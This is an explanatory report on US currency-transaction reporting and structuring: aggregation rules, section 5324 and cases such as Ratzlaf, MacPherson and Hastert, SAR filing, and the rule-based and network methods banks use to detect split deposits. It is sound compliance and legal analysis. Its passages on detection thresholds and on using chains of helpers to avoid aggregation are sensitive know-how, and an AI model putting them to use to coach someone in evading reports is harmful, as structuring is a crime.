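Banks may also hesitate because of legal risk. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* quotes Daniel Stipano, a former official at the regulator of national banks, who warned that no court has tested the safe harbour and that a court might not accept FinCEN's view that it covers fraud. A later administration could rewrite the guidance too. This uncertainty matters less for suspected money laundering, which the statute expressly covers, but a bank may not know at first which crime it is looking at.

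Even if the three banks shared what they knew, no CTR would be due, because each bank adds up only its own transactions. They could file a joint SAR. FinCEN receives reports from all of them and would be well placed to connect the deposits, but it learns of deposits below the threshold only if a bank finds them suspicious enough to report.

### The cost of linking too much

A large bank that records conductors' details on transactions starting at $500 told GAO that it often collects information it doesn't end up needing, because no CTR follows. Much of this burden falls on people who are only running errands. An employee who regularly takes a restaurant's cash to the bank may have to give her personal details many times, and some conductors refuse or walk out.

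Linking also makes reports larger. Three bank and credit union representatives told GAO that automation had increased the number of CTRs, particularly those that combine several transactions. Still, about 98 percent of the CTRs filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023 had only one to five parties. Fewer than 80,000 of the 167.5 million had more than 50, though one large bank had encountered a CTR with 750.

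Law enforcement agencies accessed 52.4 percent of CTRs with more than 50 parties during fiscal 2023, compared with 2.3 percent of all CTRs. This may not mean that the reports with more parties are more valuable. GAO warned that they may be accessed more often simply because a report with more names matches more searches. Some officials said that reports with many parties are hard to interpret and likely to come up in searches where they don't belong. Access also doesn't prove that anyone read a report, since one agency's system counts a report as accessed when a page containing its data loads.

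Simple arithmetic supports GAO's warning. Suppose each name in a report has a 1 percent chance of matching somebody's search during the year, independently of the others. The chance that a report with *n* names matches at least one search is then 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 2 percent for two names and 53 percent for 75, even though each name is equally likely to match. The model is crude, and it predicts nearly 6 percent for a report with six names, while GAO found 4.3 percent for reports with six to 50. Still, reports with more names could be accessed much more often without being any more useful.

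### How chains of links merge strangers

Groups can become very large if a bank follows every link to the next person and then keeps going. Suppose that on one business day Anna deposits $4,000 into her own account and $3,000 for the café where she works. Ben, another employee, deposits $2,000 for the café and $3,000 for his aunt Clara. If each arrow means "deposits cash for", the links look like this:

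> Anna → the café ← Ben → Clara

Anna deposited $7,000 and Ben $5,000. Of this money, $5,000 was for the café, $4,000 for Anna and $3,000 for Clara. None of these totals exceeds $10,000, so no CTR is due. But a system that groups everyone with any connection would add up all four deposits and get $12,000. Anna and Clara would then appear in the same report, although they have never met and have no money in common.

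Even if Anna is connected to the café, the café to Ben, and Ben to Clara, Anna may not be connected to Clara in a way that matters. Assuming that she is would be a mistake, and a busy intermediary makes the problem much worse. If an accountant deposits cash for 40 clients, a system that merges everyone she serves links 780 pairs of clients (40 × 39 ÷ 2), most of whom probably don't know each other. A shared address can cause the same problem if it belongs to a block of flats or an office that hundreds of companies use for their post.

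Real links are often uncertain as well, and the uncertainty accumulates, so a bank could be fairly confident about every link and still be wrong about the group. Suppose each link has a 90 percent chance of correctly showing that two parties are acting together, and the chances are independent. For a chain of three links, like the one from Anna to Clara, the chance that all are correct is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. For ten links, it is about 35 percent.

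FinCEN's guidance avoids most of this by requiring the transactions in a total to have the same conductor or the same beneficiary. Anna's deposits and Ben's deposit for Clara have neither in common. For companies, FinCEN's example combines the same owner, the same address and mixed funds, and common ownership alone is not enough. This caution lets a careful organiser avoid aggregation by using a chain of people, for instance by giving the cash to a friend who recruits the helpers, so that no helper can tell the bank whose money it is. Software that looks for networks may still detect such a chain, but that is a reason to investigate the people in it before treating them as one person.

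## When does splitting transactions become a crime?

People can get around the aggregation rules by waiting a day or using a second bank. Congress addressed these gaps by making it a crime to use them for the purpose of avoiding a currency transaction report (CTR), not by making banks add up more cash.

### What the law forbids

The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, usually known as section 5324, forbids three acts when a person does them to evade a reporting requirement:

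- causing a bank to fail to file a report that it had to file, or trying to;
- causing a bank to file a report that omits or misstates an important fact, or trying to;
- structuring a transaction, helping someone else to structure one, or trying to do either.

Suppose the owner of the $27,000 takes it all to one bank. If he bribes the teller not to file the report, he commits the first act. If he claims the cash belongs to his cousin, so that the report names the wrong beneficiary, he commits the second. But if he deposits $9,000 at each of three unconnected banks, no bank has to file a report, so none can omit or misstate one. Only the ban on structuring covers him, because Treasury's definition includes small transactions at several institutions or on several days if their purpose is to evade the report.

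The same three prohibitions now apply outside banks. Congress extended them in 1992 to people who take cash across the border. In 2001 it extended them to evasion of the reports that car dealers, jewellers and other businesses file, and to evasion of special local orders, such as the $1,000 reporting threshold for money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico. Someone there who splits $2,700 into three payments of $900 to avoid that threshold may be committing a crime, even though the total is far below $10,000.

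The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine, or both. It rises to ten years and twice the fine if the person breaks another federal law at the same time, or if the offence is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. A drug dealer who splits up his takings could easily meet either condition.

### Why Congress needed a new offence

Before 1986, it wasn't clear that a customer who split his deposits had broken any law. The Bank Secrecy Act allowed Treasury to require reports of large cash transactions from both customers and financial institutions, but Treasury required them only from the institutions. So a customer who kept each deposit small hadn't violated a reporting requirement, and often his bank hadn't either.

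Prosecutors resorted to more general criminal laws, according to the opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). One punished anyone who used a trick or scheme to conceal an important fact from a federal agency. Another punished anyone who wilfully caused an act that would have been a crime if he had done it himself.

In *United States v. Tobon-Builes* (1983), the defendant had used about $185,200 in cash to buy some 21 cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000, under several names, some of them false. He argued that he couldn't have concealed anything because he had no duty to report his transactions. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this, finding it enough that he knew about the reports and had purposely stopped the banks from filing them.

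Two years later, in *United States v. Anzalone*, the First Circuit refused to treat structuring as a crime under the same general laws, and two more appeals decisions reached similar results in 1986. These courts held either that customers had no duty to avoid structuring or that only limited forms of it were criminal. The Eleventh Circuit itself issued one of the 1986 decisions, so the law could be uncertain even within one region.

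Congress meant Section 5324, which took effect in January 1987, to settle the matter. A Senate committee report gave the example of a person who uses $18,000 in cash to buy two $9,000 cashier's cheques, at two banks or on two days, so that no bank will file a CTR. That would be a crime, but making the same purchases for any other reason would not. Splitting $2,000 into four payments of $500 would not be a crime either, because nobody would have had to report the $2,000.

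### Did the customer have to know it was illegal?

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at a Nevada casino, which gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash and said he didn't want a written report. An official told him the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000, but could take a cashier's cheque for the full amount without reporting it. The casino then provided a limousine and sent an employee with him to local banks.

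The banks had to report large cash transactions too, so Ratzlaf bought $9,500 cheques, each from a different bank. At some banks, he and his wife tried to buy two cheques, learned that the bank would have to file a report, and cancelled. He paid off $76,000 of the debt this way, which works out to eight cheques. Prosecutors charged Ratzlaf, his wife and the casino employee who had gone with them.

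Ratzlaf admitted splitting the cash to avoid the reports but said he hadn't known this was a crime. At the time, the criminal penalty applied only to a person "willfully violating" the reporting laws, and the trial judge had told the jury that it didn't need to find that Ratzlaf knew structuring was unlawful. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the jury did need to find this, and reversed his conviction.

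Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion relied mainly on the statute's wording. The ban on structuring already required a purpose to evade the reports, so "willfully" would add nothing if it meant only that purpose. In her reading, appeals courts had required an intention to disobey the law when they applied the same word to neighbouring duties, such as a bank's duty to file CTRs. She saw no reason to give the word a different meaning for each duty it governed.

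The government argued that ordinary people don't structure cash innocently, so intending to evade the report was wrongful enough. Ginsburg replied that a small business owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, because she hopes to avoid a tax audit. Other people might fear that the bank's reports would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. She also quoted an 1873 decision in which the Court said that a careful man could legally avoid a two-cent duty on cheques for $20 or more by paying a $20 debt with two $10 cheques.

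Justice Blackmun, writing for the dissenters, started from the general rule that ignorance of the law is no defence. He thought the comparison with banks was misleading, because a bank that deliberately fails to file a report it knows is required must know that it is breaking the law, whereas a customer can know about the bank's duty without realising that he has one of his own. Blackmun considered it wilful enough that the customer knew about the bank's duty and set out to defeat it, and he thought such a customer had little reason to be surprised that the law applied to his cash transactions.

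He also rejected the comparison with tax. The tax system expects people to arrange their affairs to pay less and still works when they do, but someone who evades a CTR deprives the government of all the information the report was meant to provide. Ten of the eleven appeals courts to consider the question had agreed with his reading. He warned that requiring proof of knowledge of illegality would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. Ginsburg answered that juries could infer this knowledge from a defendant's conduct, as they already did for other reporting offences.

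In the short term, Blackmun was largely right. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived chapter of its manual for prosecutors, explains that agents generally had no evidence that their suspects knew structuring was illegal. Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people who had already been tried began asking courts to overturn their convictions. These problems were partly due to timing, because agents had investigated those cases under the old rule. Treasury could also have made ignorance a less plausible defence. In 1988 it had proposed that banks tell cash customers about the ban on structuring, but it withdrew the proposal the next year.

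On 23 September 1994, about eight months after the decision, Congress gave section 5324 its own criminal penalty and left out the word "willfully". Williams argues in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes* that the Supreme Court's stricter reading may still apply to other financial offences that use the word.

### What prosecutors must prove now

The Second Circuit's *United States v. MacPherson* (2005) sets out three things that the prosecution has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt:

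- the defendant structured transactions;
- he knew that the institutions had a legal duty to report cash transactions above $10,000;
- he intended to evade that reporting requirement.

The prosecution doesn't have to show that the defendant knew structuring was illegal, or that the money came from a crime. Money laundering, a separate offence, does require criminal proceeds. The government can also seize structured money without convicting anyone.

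The prosecution also does not have to prove why the defendant wanted to avoid the report, because the law distinguishes purpose from motive. If a man keeps his deposits small so that no CTR will reveal them to his ex-wife, his purpose is to avoid the report and his motive is to deceive her. An appeals court dismissed a similar motive as irrelevant in 1992, and the Second Circuit later cited that decision with approval.

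Ginsburg's business owner would therefore probably be guilty today. In *Ratzlaf*, the government accepted that under its reading of the law she could be prosecuted unless she had a special exemption, and Congress later adopted much the same reading. Blackmun doubted that the law would apply to her, since a person with legitimate business reasons for frequent deposits isn't evading anything. But that would protect her only if she had such a reason, and in Ginsburg's example she was trying to keep information from the tax authorities.

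### How a pattern can reveal purpose

William MacPherson was a New York City police officer who also owned rental property. Between 26 September 2000 and 16 January 2001, he made 32 cash deposits totalling $258,100 at three Staten Island banks. On six days in October and November, he deposited $9,000 at each of the three banks, for a total of $27,000 a day. No bank received more than $10,000 from him in a day, so none of the deposits required a currency transaction report (CTR).

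The prosecution suggested that MacPherson had hidden the cash from a man who was suing him for $2.5 million over an injury at one of his properties, and had returned it to the banks once the lawsuit was settled. It didn't claim that the money came from crime, and it had no direct evidence of what he knew or intended. A jury convicted him, but the trial judge considered the evidence insufficient and set the verdict aside.

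The appeals court restored it. The evidence suggested that MacPherson had held the money for some time, so he didn't need to deposit it in instalments as he would if he were earning it week by week. He had gone to great trouble to keep every deposit below the threshold, and the court did not believe it could be a coincidence that 23 of them were between $9,000 and $9,200.

MacPherson's earlier transactions also suggested that he knew about the reports. He had withdrawn $220,000 in cash on four occasions in 1998 and 1999, and the bank had filed a CTR each time. A manager testified that she normally filled in the form with the customer across the desk from her. The court considered this strong supporting evidence, but it held that a pattern like MacPherson's could be enough without it.

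The amounts don't have to be just below the threshold. In a 1987 case that the Second Circuit relied on, a defendant and his associates spent $117,000 in cash on $1,000 money orders at banks across New York City. The court accepted that he might not have known about the reporting rule, but the jury was entitled to conclude that he had.

These decisions are easy to read too broadly. When a defendant challenges the evidence on appeal, the court interprets it in the prosecution's favour and asks whether any reasonable jury could have convicted him, not whether the jury reached the most likely explanation. Another jury could have acquitted MacPherson after seeing the same deposits.

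### A change after the bank's questions

Prosecutors had stronger evidence against Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, because he changed his behaviour soon after his bank told him about the threshold. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement*, he made fifteen cash withdrawals of $50,000 each from three banks between June 2010 and April 2012. He gave the money to "Individual A", a man he had agreed to pay $3.5 million to compensate him for past misconduct and keep it secret. Prosecutors later said the misconduct was sexual abuse of the man when he was 14 and Hastert was his wrestling coach.

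Hastert was not evading CTRs at this stage, because each withdrawal was far above the threshold. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Position Paper as to Sentencing Factors* (2016), a bank compliance officer preparing for a routine examination noticed seven of the withdrawals in April 2012. A teller supervisor then gave Hastert a pamphlet explaining that the bank had to report cash transactions over $10,000 and that structuring was illegal.

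Hastert told another bank official that the withdrawals were none of his business. When the official pressed him, Hastert said he was using the cash to make investments and buy stocks. The official pointed out that people can't buy stocks with cash.

Hastert made no withdrawals from that bank for about three months. In July 2012 he started again, but now he usually took out $9,000 at a time. He made the same change at the other two banks, and began withdrawing similar amounts from a new account at a fourth. By December 2014 he had withdrawn $952,000 in this way on at least 106 occasions.

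Comparing the two periods rules out many of the innocent explanations. Hastert was still paying the same man $50,000 at a time, so his need for cash hadn't changed, but collecting it in $9,000 withdrawals took six trips instead of one. He had also learned from the pamphlet that structuring was a crime, so prosecutors could probably have met even the stricter test from *Ratzlaf*.

He gave FBI agents another reason in December 2014, saying that the bank had given him "a real hassle" about the $50,000 withdrawals and that he didn't want it calling him all the time. Avoiding a bank's questions isn't quite the same as avoiding a report to the government, and a jury might have had to decide which he intended. But in October 2015 he pleaded guilty to structuring and admitted that he had evaded the reports to keep the agreement secret.

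Hastert's plea agreement gave the maximum sentence as five years. His structured withdrawals came to far more than $100,000 a year, so prosecutors evidently don't always seek the ten-year maximum when the total is large. Both sides expected the advisory sentencing range to be zero to six months. The judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement by the United States Attorney's Office Following the Sentencing*.

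### Innocent explanations

Dewey Taylor owned a liquor store in Buffalo, New York, and often deposited cash at a credit union. On each of seven days between March 2008 and November 2009, he made two or three deposits that exceeded $10,000 together but not individually. On 9 May 2008, for example, he put $9,100 into the store's account and $2,000 into his own. A jury convicted him of structuring on all seven days and of conspiring to distribute cocaine. In *United States v. Taylor* (2016), the Second Circuit upheld the drug conviction but reversed all seven structuring convictions.

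Taylor had made each day's deposits with the same teller at the same branch, generally within seconds or minutes of each other. The credit union's policy was to add such deposits together and file a CTR, so splitting them would not have prevented a report. Prosecutors had no evidence that Taylor thought it would, or even that the credit union had failed to file the reports.

He had also made 17 single deposits of more than $10,000 during the same period. Four days after the $9,100 and $2,000 deposits, he put $15,000 into the store's account in a single deposit. He twice deposited $10,100, when holding back $100 would have avoided a report. At the appeal hearing, the government suggested that the large deposits might have been the store's legitimate takings and the split ones drug money, but it had never presented that theory to the jury.

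Someone who saw only the seven split deposits could reasonably have suspected structuring. The 17 large deposits made structuring much less likely, and the credit union's records contained both. Taylor's case is a good reason to examine all of a customer's transactions before drawing conclusions from the suspicious ones. The court also observed that most successful prosecutions that reached the appeals courts included some evidence of intent besides the transactions.

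Another innocent explanation is that the customer misunderstood what the bank's form was for. In a 1993 case that MacPherson's lawyers cited, a man brought $16,700 in cash to a bank, and the teller told him that she would have to fill out a form for a deposit over $10,000. He deposited $3,000 instead, and the rest in small amounts over the next two days. The Sixth Circuit found no evidence that he had meant to evade a government report, because the teller hadn't told him that the form was one, and as far as he knew it could have been the bank's own paperwork. The Second Circuit left open whether it would have decided that case the same way.

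Courts have had more trouble with people who want privacy. In a 1992 case that the U.S. Supreme Court has mentioned, a man received a large cash gift from an elderly woman who kept hundreds of thousands of dollars in her house. He deposited it in amounts under $10,000, and the government tried to take the money. The Third Circuit held that a jury could accept his explanation that he was respecting her privacy and feared that information about her might lead to a burglary. This is hard to reconcile with the view that motive is irrelevant, since he may have wanted to avoid the reports for those reasons.

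A shopkeeper who takes in $9,000 a day has a simpler defence, because she deposits whatever is in the till. Her sales records should show that she never had a larger sum to split, and her deposits should rise and fall with her trade. If she sometimes takes in $11,000, she can point to the days when she deposited all of it and let the bank file a CTR. But her bank may not have her sales records, and it must report a suspicious pattern without waiting for the proof a criminal court would require.

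## How do banks find splitting that the daily total misses?

Banks look for splitting by monitoring each customer's cash transactions over days or weeks, whether or not any single day's total requires a currency transaction report (CTR). Software or an employee flags unusual patterns, an analyst investigates, and the bank decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR).

A bank that can look at only one day at a time will miss most structuring. Slides by the accounting firm CLA (2018) quote FinCEN's 2006 penalty against the Foster Bank, which used a log of large cash transactions to spot possible structuring. The log didn't show a customer's total over several days, so managers couldn't adequately tell whether anyone was splitting cash. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the part of the examiners' manual that covers suspicious activity, says a filter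 that reacts only to daily cash above $10,000 may need refining, because structured deposits are often slightly smaller than that.

### Where an alert comes from

Suppose the man with $27,000 in cash makes three $9,000 deposits at the same branch, one each on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The bank's main computer system records each deposit. Monitoring software reads these records, along with those of withdrawals, transfers and cash-machine transactions, and raises an alert if the deposits meet the conditions of one of the bank's rules. Large banks usually work this way. At a small bank, an employee may instead review regular reports of cash activity, some of which cover a rolling 30 days.

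Alerts also come from people. A teller may notice that a customer has brought in nearly the same amount three days in a row. A grand jury subpoena about a customer should prompt the bank to review that customer's account, although FFIEC notes that the subpoena doesn't by itself require a SAR.

### Three rules and a ten-day record

Banks choose their own rules and settings, so the figures below are invented, except for the $7,000 to $10,000 band, which is one of FFIEC's examples. The table shows ten business days of cash deposits by the man and by a shop that banks its takings every evening. The shop's first four totals include deposits from the week before, when the man deposited no cash.

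| Day | Man's deposit | Man's five-day total | Shop's deposit | Shop's five-day total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Monday) | $0 | $0 | $8,200 | $44,600 |
| 2 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $7,900 | $44,700 |
| 3 | $9,000 | $18,000 | $8,600 | $44,800 |
| 4 | $9,000 | $27,000 | $9,100 | $44,900 |
| 5 (Friday) | $0 | $27,000 | $11,400 | $45,200 |
| 6 (Monday) | $0 | $27,000 | $8,400 | $45,400 |
| 7 | $0 | $18,000 | $7,600 | $45,100 |
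| 8 | $300 | $9,300 | $8,800 | $45,300 |
| 9 | $0 | $300 | $9,300 | $45,500 |
| 10 (Friday) | $0 | $300 | $11,900 | $46,000 |

The simplest rule is a rolling total. If *x*ₜ is the cash a customer deposits on day *t*, the total over the last *w* days is

> *S*ₜ = *x*ₜ + *x*ₜ₋₁ + … + *x*ₜ₋*w*₊₁

and the software raises an alert when *S*ₜ exceeds a limit. With a window of five days and a limit of $25,000, the man triggers an alert on day 4, when his total reaches $27,000. The shop is over the limit every day.

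A rolling total takes no notice of how the customer arrived at the sum. A near-threshold count does, by counting deposits in a band just under $10,000:

> *C* = the number of deposits in the window with $7,000 ≤ *x* ≤ $10,000

Suppose three such deposits in ten days trigger an alert. The man has exactly three, while the shop has eight, because only its two Friday deposits are too large for the band. So a rule designed to catch structuring flags the shop more strongly than the man, only because the shop's usual takings are about $9,000 a day.

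A baseline compares the customer with his own past. One common way is to work out how far the current total is from his usual total, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of the ups and downs):

> *z* = (*S*ₜ − *μ*) ÷ *σ*

Here *μ* is the customer's average five-day total over the past year and *σ* is its standard deviation. Suppose the man usually deposits about $500 in cash over five days, with a standard deviation of $500. On day 4 his score is (27,000 − 500) ÷ 500, or 53. The shop averages $45,000 with a standard deviation of $2,500, so even its highest total in the table gives a score of only (46,000 − 45,000) ÷ 2,500, or 0.4. If the bank sets the alert threshold at 3, only the man triggers an alert.

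The baseline clearly does best on this record, but it doesn't work for a new customer, who has no past to compare with. It can also flag ordinary business. A good week before Christmas that brought the shop $54,000 would score 3.6 and trigger an alert. The baseline can also miss activity that is unusual for the type of business. FFIEC gives the example of a cheque-cashing business that regularly deposits large amounts of cash. The deposits may match its own history, but such a business would normally withdraw cash to pay its customers. Some systems therefore also compare a customer with similar customers.

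Banks can also combine rules, for instance by applying a broad rule to every account and a narrower one to the accounts the first rule flags. Requiring both a near-threshold count of three and a baseline score above 3 would avoid flagging the shop, even in its Christmas week if the larger deposits fell outside the band. But each extra condition also creates another way to miss real structuring. FFIEC expects managers to be able to explain their settings and to test them periodically.

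If the man had instead taken $9,000 to each of three unconnected banks, each would see a rolling total of $9,000 and a near-threshold count of one, neither of which is enough. His baseline score would still be 17 at each bank if he were an established customer with the same history at all three. But many people make a single unusual deposit, perhaps after selling a car, so an analyst would have much less evidence of splitting.

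### From an alert to a report

An alert means only that the deposits met a rule's conditions. FFIEC notes that someone who sells a property or receives an inheritance may easily trigger one. The analyst therefore starts with what the bank already knows about the customer, such as his occupation, the activity he told the bank to expect and his past transactions, and may also search public sources. For the shop, she would find years of similar deposits and a CTR for most Fridays, and could close the alert quickly. For the man, she might find a salaried employee who is paid by bank transfer and has no obvious source of $27,000 in cash.

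If she can't explain the deposits, she usually passes her findings to the person or committee that decides whether to file a SAR. In a small bank, one employee may do several of these jobs.

eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to file a SAR for structuring if the transactions add up to at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the customer designed them to evade a report. The bank doesn't have to find out what crime, if any, lies behind the cash.

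The same regulation also requires a bank to report transactions of $5,000 or more that aren't the sort the customer would normally make, if it has looked at the available facts and knows of no reasonable explanation. This ground may fit the man even better, because the bank could file without being sure that he cared about the $10,000 threshold.

### Is being close to $10,000 enough?

WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note, says that for years many banks believed regulators expected a structuring SAR whenever a customer's smaller cash transactions added up to more than $10,000 in a day. They often filed on small businesses and restaurants that had ordinary reasons for making several deposits. A bank has little to gain from not filing, because an examiner can criticise it for a missing report, but the customer never learns about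 an unnecessary one.

FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, issued with four federal banking regulators on 9 October 2025, explains that one or more transactions at or near the CTR threshold do not by themselves require a SAR. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the report. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* adds that John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible for financial intelligence, considered the time and money spent reporting legitimate businesses for structuring inefficient and unnecessary.

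This didn't change the law, which had always depended on purpose. Banks still need programmes that can detect structuring, and a footnote allows them to keep using suitably tailored automated monitoring. A high count of near-threshold deposits can still raise an alert, but the analyst shouldn't recommend a SAR just because the count was high, so the shop's eight deposits between $7,000 and $10,000 don't require one on their own.

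The answer is less helpful about cases in the middle, because it doesn't list what else would give a bank reason to suspect evasion. A customer who changes his transactions after learning about the report, as Dennis Hastert and Waldemar Ratzlaf did, is a fairly clear example. The man with $27,000 hasn't done that, but his deposits are a sharp break from his past, and it is hard to see why anyone with all that cash at home would make three trips. That probably gives the bank reason to suspect him, though careful analysts could disagree. FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has a sound process.

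The October 2025 answers also dropped the expectation that banks record why they decided not to file a SAR. FFIEC's manual still advises keeping such a record, but a notice at the top refers examiners to the newer guidance. If a bank wants a record anyway, a short statement will usually do. The change saves work, and WilmerHale reports that banks had been spending heavily on these records to protect themselves. But a bank that doesn't note why it closed an alert may find it harder to check whether its rules are any good, or to notice that different analysts have dismissed alerts about the same customer several times.

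### The deadline

A bank must file a SAR within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one. If it has no suspect when it detects those facts, it can take up to another 30 days to identify one. In urgent cases, such as ongoing laundering, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

The 30 days start when the analyst concludes that the deposits are suspicious, not when the software flags them. If the software flags the man's deposits on Thursday 5 March and the analyst reaches that conclusion on 16 March, the SAR is due by 15 April. FFIEC asks for the review to take a reasonable time but sets no fixed limit, so a bank with too few analysts could have a long queue of alerts and still file every SAR within the deadline. The CLA slides quote a 2012 penalty against HSBC's American bank, whose department for investigating alerts was severely understaffed. Under a rule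 that FinCEN proposed in April 2026, repeatedly failing to carry out controls for lack of resources could count as a serious failure of a bank's programme, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026).

The SAR has boxes for the type of activity, but the most important part is the narrative, where the bank explains what happened and why it seems suspicious. In the man's case, the narrative might describe the three deposits, his usual cash activity and anything he told the teller. The bank can attach a spreadsheet of the transactions. It keeps a copy of the SAR and the supporting documents for five years.

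If he carries on, the bank can file again. Under FinCEN's suggested timetable, the bank files the first SAR on day 30 after detection and a second by day 150, covering the 90 days of activity up to day 120. Under the October 2025 answers, banks may rely on their normal monitoring after a SAR and don't have to review the customer separately each time, as many had thought.

### Why the customer doesn't find out

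A bank may not tell a customer about a SAR or disclose anything that would reveal that one exists. This ban covers the bank's directors, employees and agents, and a similar ban covers government officials. If the man sues somebody and his lawyer demands the SAR, the bank must refuse and inform FinCEN. The absence of a SAR is also confidential, which makes sense because if a bank denied filing whenever it truthfully could, its silence at other times would reveal that it had filed.

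The bank has to keep secret that it reported the deposits. The deposits themselves aren't secret in the same way, since the man can see them on his statement.

Secrecy presumably stops a suspect from moving his money or destroying records. It also protects bank staff, as does a federal law that shields the bank and its employees from civil liability for reporting. But secrecy means an innocent customer can't correct a mistake in a report he doesn't know about. The analyst's check before the bank files the report may be the only time anyone considers an innocent explanation, and she may have to do it without asking him directly.

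### Looking for groups of accounts

The rolling total, the near-threshold count and the baseline each check one customer at a time, so three helpers who deposit $9,000 each look like three people who each made one unusual deposit. The pattern becomes clearer when all three transfer the money to its owner a few days later.

Researchers look for such patterns by treating a bank's data as a network, with accounts as points and payments as arrows between them. In a many-to-one pattern, several accounts pay into one, and in a one-to-many pattern, one account pays out to several. In a scatter-gather pattern, one account sends money through several intermediaries to a single destination. In a gather-scatter pattern, one account collects money from many accounts and then pays out to many.

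Cash makes this harder because a cash deposit has no sending account. In the example, the network starts with the helpers and contains only the gathering half of the pattern, so these methods are better suited to following money already in the banking system than to catching the original deposits.

Banks can find scatter-gather by marking the money that leaves an account and following it, as *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (2025) explains. Say a company transfers $9,000 to each of three helpers, who send all of it to a second company. If the second company received $30,000 in total, 90 percent of its incoming money is marked. The software flags any account where the marked share reaches a chosen level, such as 40 percent.

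Another way is to measure the shape of the network around each account. Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML against Smurfing*, give every account a score between −1 and 1 based on the accounts it deals with and the accounts that those deal with in turn. In the simplest case, with one possible destination, the score is

> the share of intermediaries that deal with the destination − the share of pairs of intermediaries that deal with each other

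The company's three helpers all deal with the destination and none deal with each other, so the score is 1. If two of the helpers also paid each other, one of the three pairs would be connected and the score would fall to about 0.67. Helpers in a laundering scheme usually have no reason to do business together, but family members and neighbouring shops often do.

Innocent payments can form the same shape. Suppose three people pay a shop by bank transfer and also pay the same electricity company. The version of the score that ignores the direction of payments gives the shop a 1, the same score as the company with the helpers. A bank can reduce this problem by removing very busy accounts, such as utilities, before it calculates the scores. Deprez and colleagues mainly divided the network into communities of closely connected accounts instead, and discarded payments between communities. On one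 data set, this kept nearly all the scatter-gather payments but lost 57 percent of the gather-scatter ones.

### How well do the network methods work?

Deprez and colleagues tested their score only on simulated data. They generated 66 networks, added three or five smurfing patterns to each, and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring accounts belonged to a pattern. On average about half did. When they fed the scores and some details of neighbouring accounts into a decision tree, a model that learns a series of if-then rules, the figure rose to 98 percent.

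That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a third of the networks started with only 100 accounts, and smurfing patterns made up between 40 and 74 percent of the accounts in those networks, far more than any bank would have. The result also depended on who the helpers were. Counting one type of pattern at a time, the decision tree got 78 percent of its top ten right when the pattern had no connection to the rest of the network, but only 34 percent when the helpers were existing customers with ordinary payments of their own.

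A larger test used simulated data on about two million accounts and 176 million payments, from a simulator built by IBM researchers. Deprez and colleagues counted an account as a laundering account if more than 10 percent of its payments were part of a laundering scheme, and about 0.2 percent of accounts met that definition. Of the 1,000 accounts that the best version of their own method ranked most suspicious, 3.8 percent were laundering accounts, compared with 48 percent for GraphSAGE, a neural network that learns from each account's connections.

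GraphSAGE did that well only when it had details such as the amounts and numbers of payments, the currencies and the other banks involved. With only the connections between accounts, it scored 2.7 percent. The shape of the network was fairly little help, so a bank that replaced its rules about amounts with a search for shapes would probably do worse. Neural networks also don't produce reasons that an analyst could put into a SAR narrative, whereas she can explain a high score from Deprez and colleagues' method by pointing to the three accounts that passed on the money.

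Older methods did badly in the same tests. FlowScope, published in 2020, looks for intermediaries that pass on nearly everything they receive, and on the IBM data it was no better than chance. AutoAudit, from the same year, rearranges the table of payments so that groups of connected accounts stand out. It ran out of memory on networks of 100,000 accounts, while its creators had tested it on networks of fewer than 17,000.

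*Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (Tariq and Hassani, 2026) combines the shape of the payment network with the movement of money. The method follows payments from each account for up to five steps and estimates how much of the original amount is carried forward, counting the smaller of the incoming and outgoing amounts at each step. If a company sends $9,000 to each of three helpers and each forwards $8,800 to the same destination, the method counts $26,400 as having reached it. One version uses only payments that happened in the right order, so that a helper can't appear to forward money before receiving it.

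The method also groups accounts into communities, giving more weight to payments that make up a large share of what the sender pays out, what the receiver takes in, or both. This is meant to keep a group together even if its money passes through a very busy account, because a payment that is a tiny fraction of that account's business may still be most of what the helper sends. The software then looks for many-to-one and one-to-many patterns within each community and passes all these measurements to a model trained on payments already labelled as suspicious or legitimate.

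Tariq and Hassani tested it on six data sets from IBM's simulator and one real data set. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of suspicious payments found. Their method scored more than 8 percent higher than the best existing methods on one of the simulated sets, but no more than 1 percent higher on the real one. The real set contained about 13.5 million payments in the cryptocurrency Ethereum rather than bank records, and its labels marked accounts involved in phishing, which means tricking people into handing over money or passwords.

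Many-to-one patterns are especially hard to spot when the receiving account already receives many payments. *SALT-GNN* (2026) found that neural networks of this kind perform worse on such accounts. Three transfers from helpers are easy to notice in an account that normally receives a salary once a month, but much harder to notice among payments from a wholesaler's several hundred customers.

### Why simulated results may not carry over

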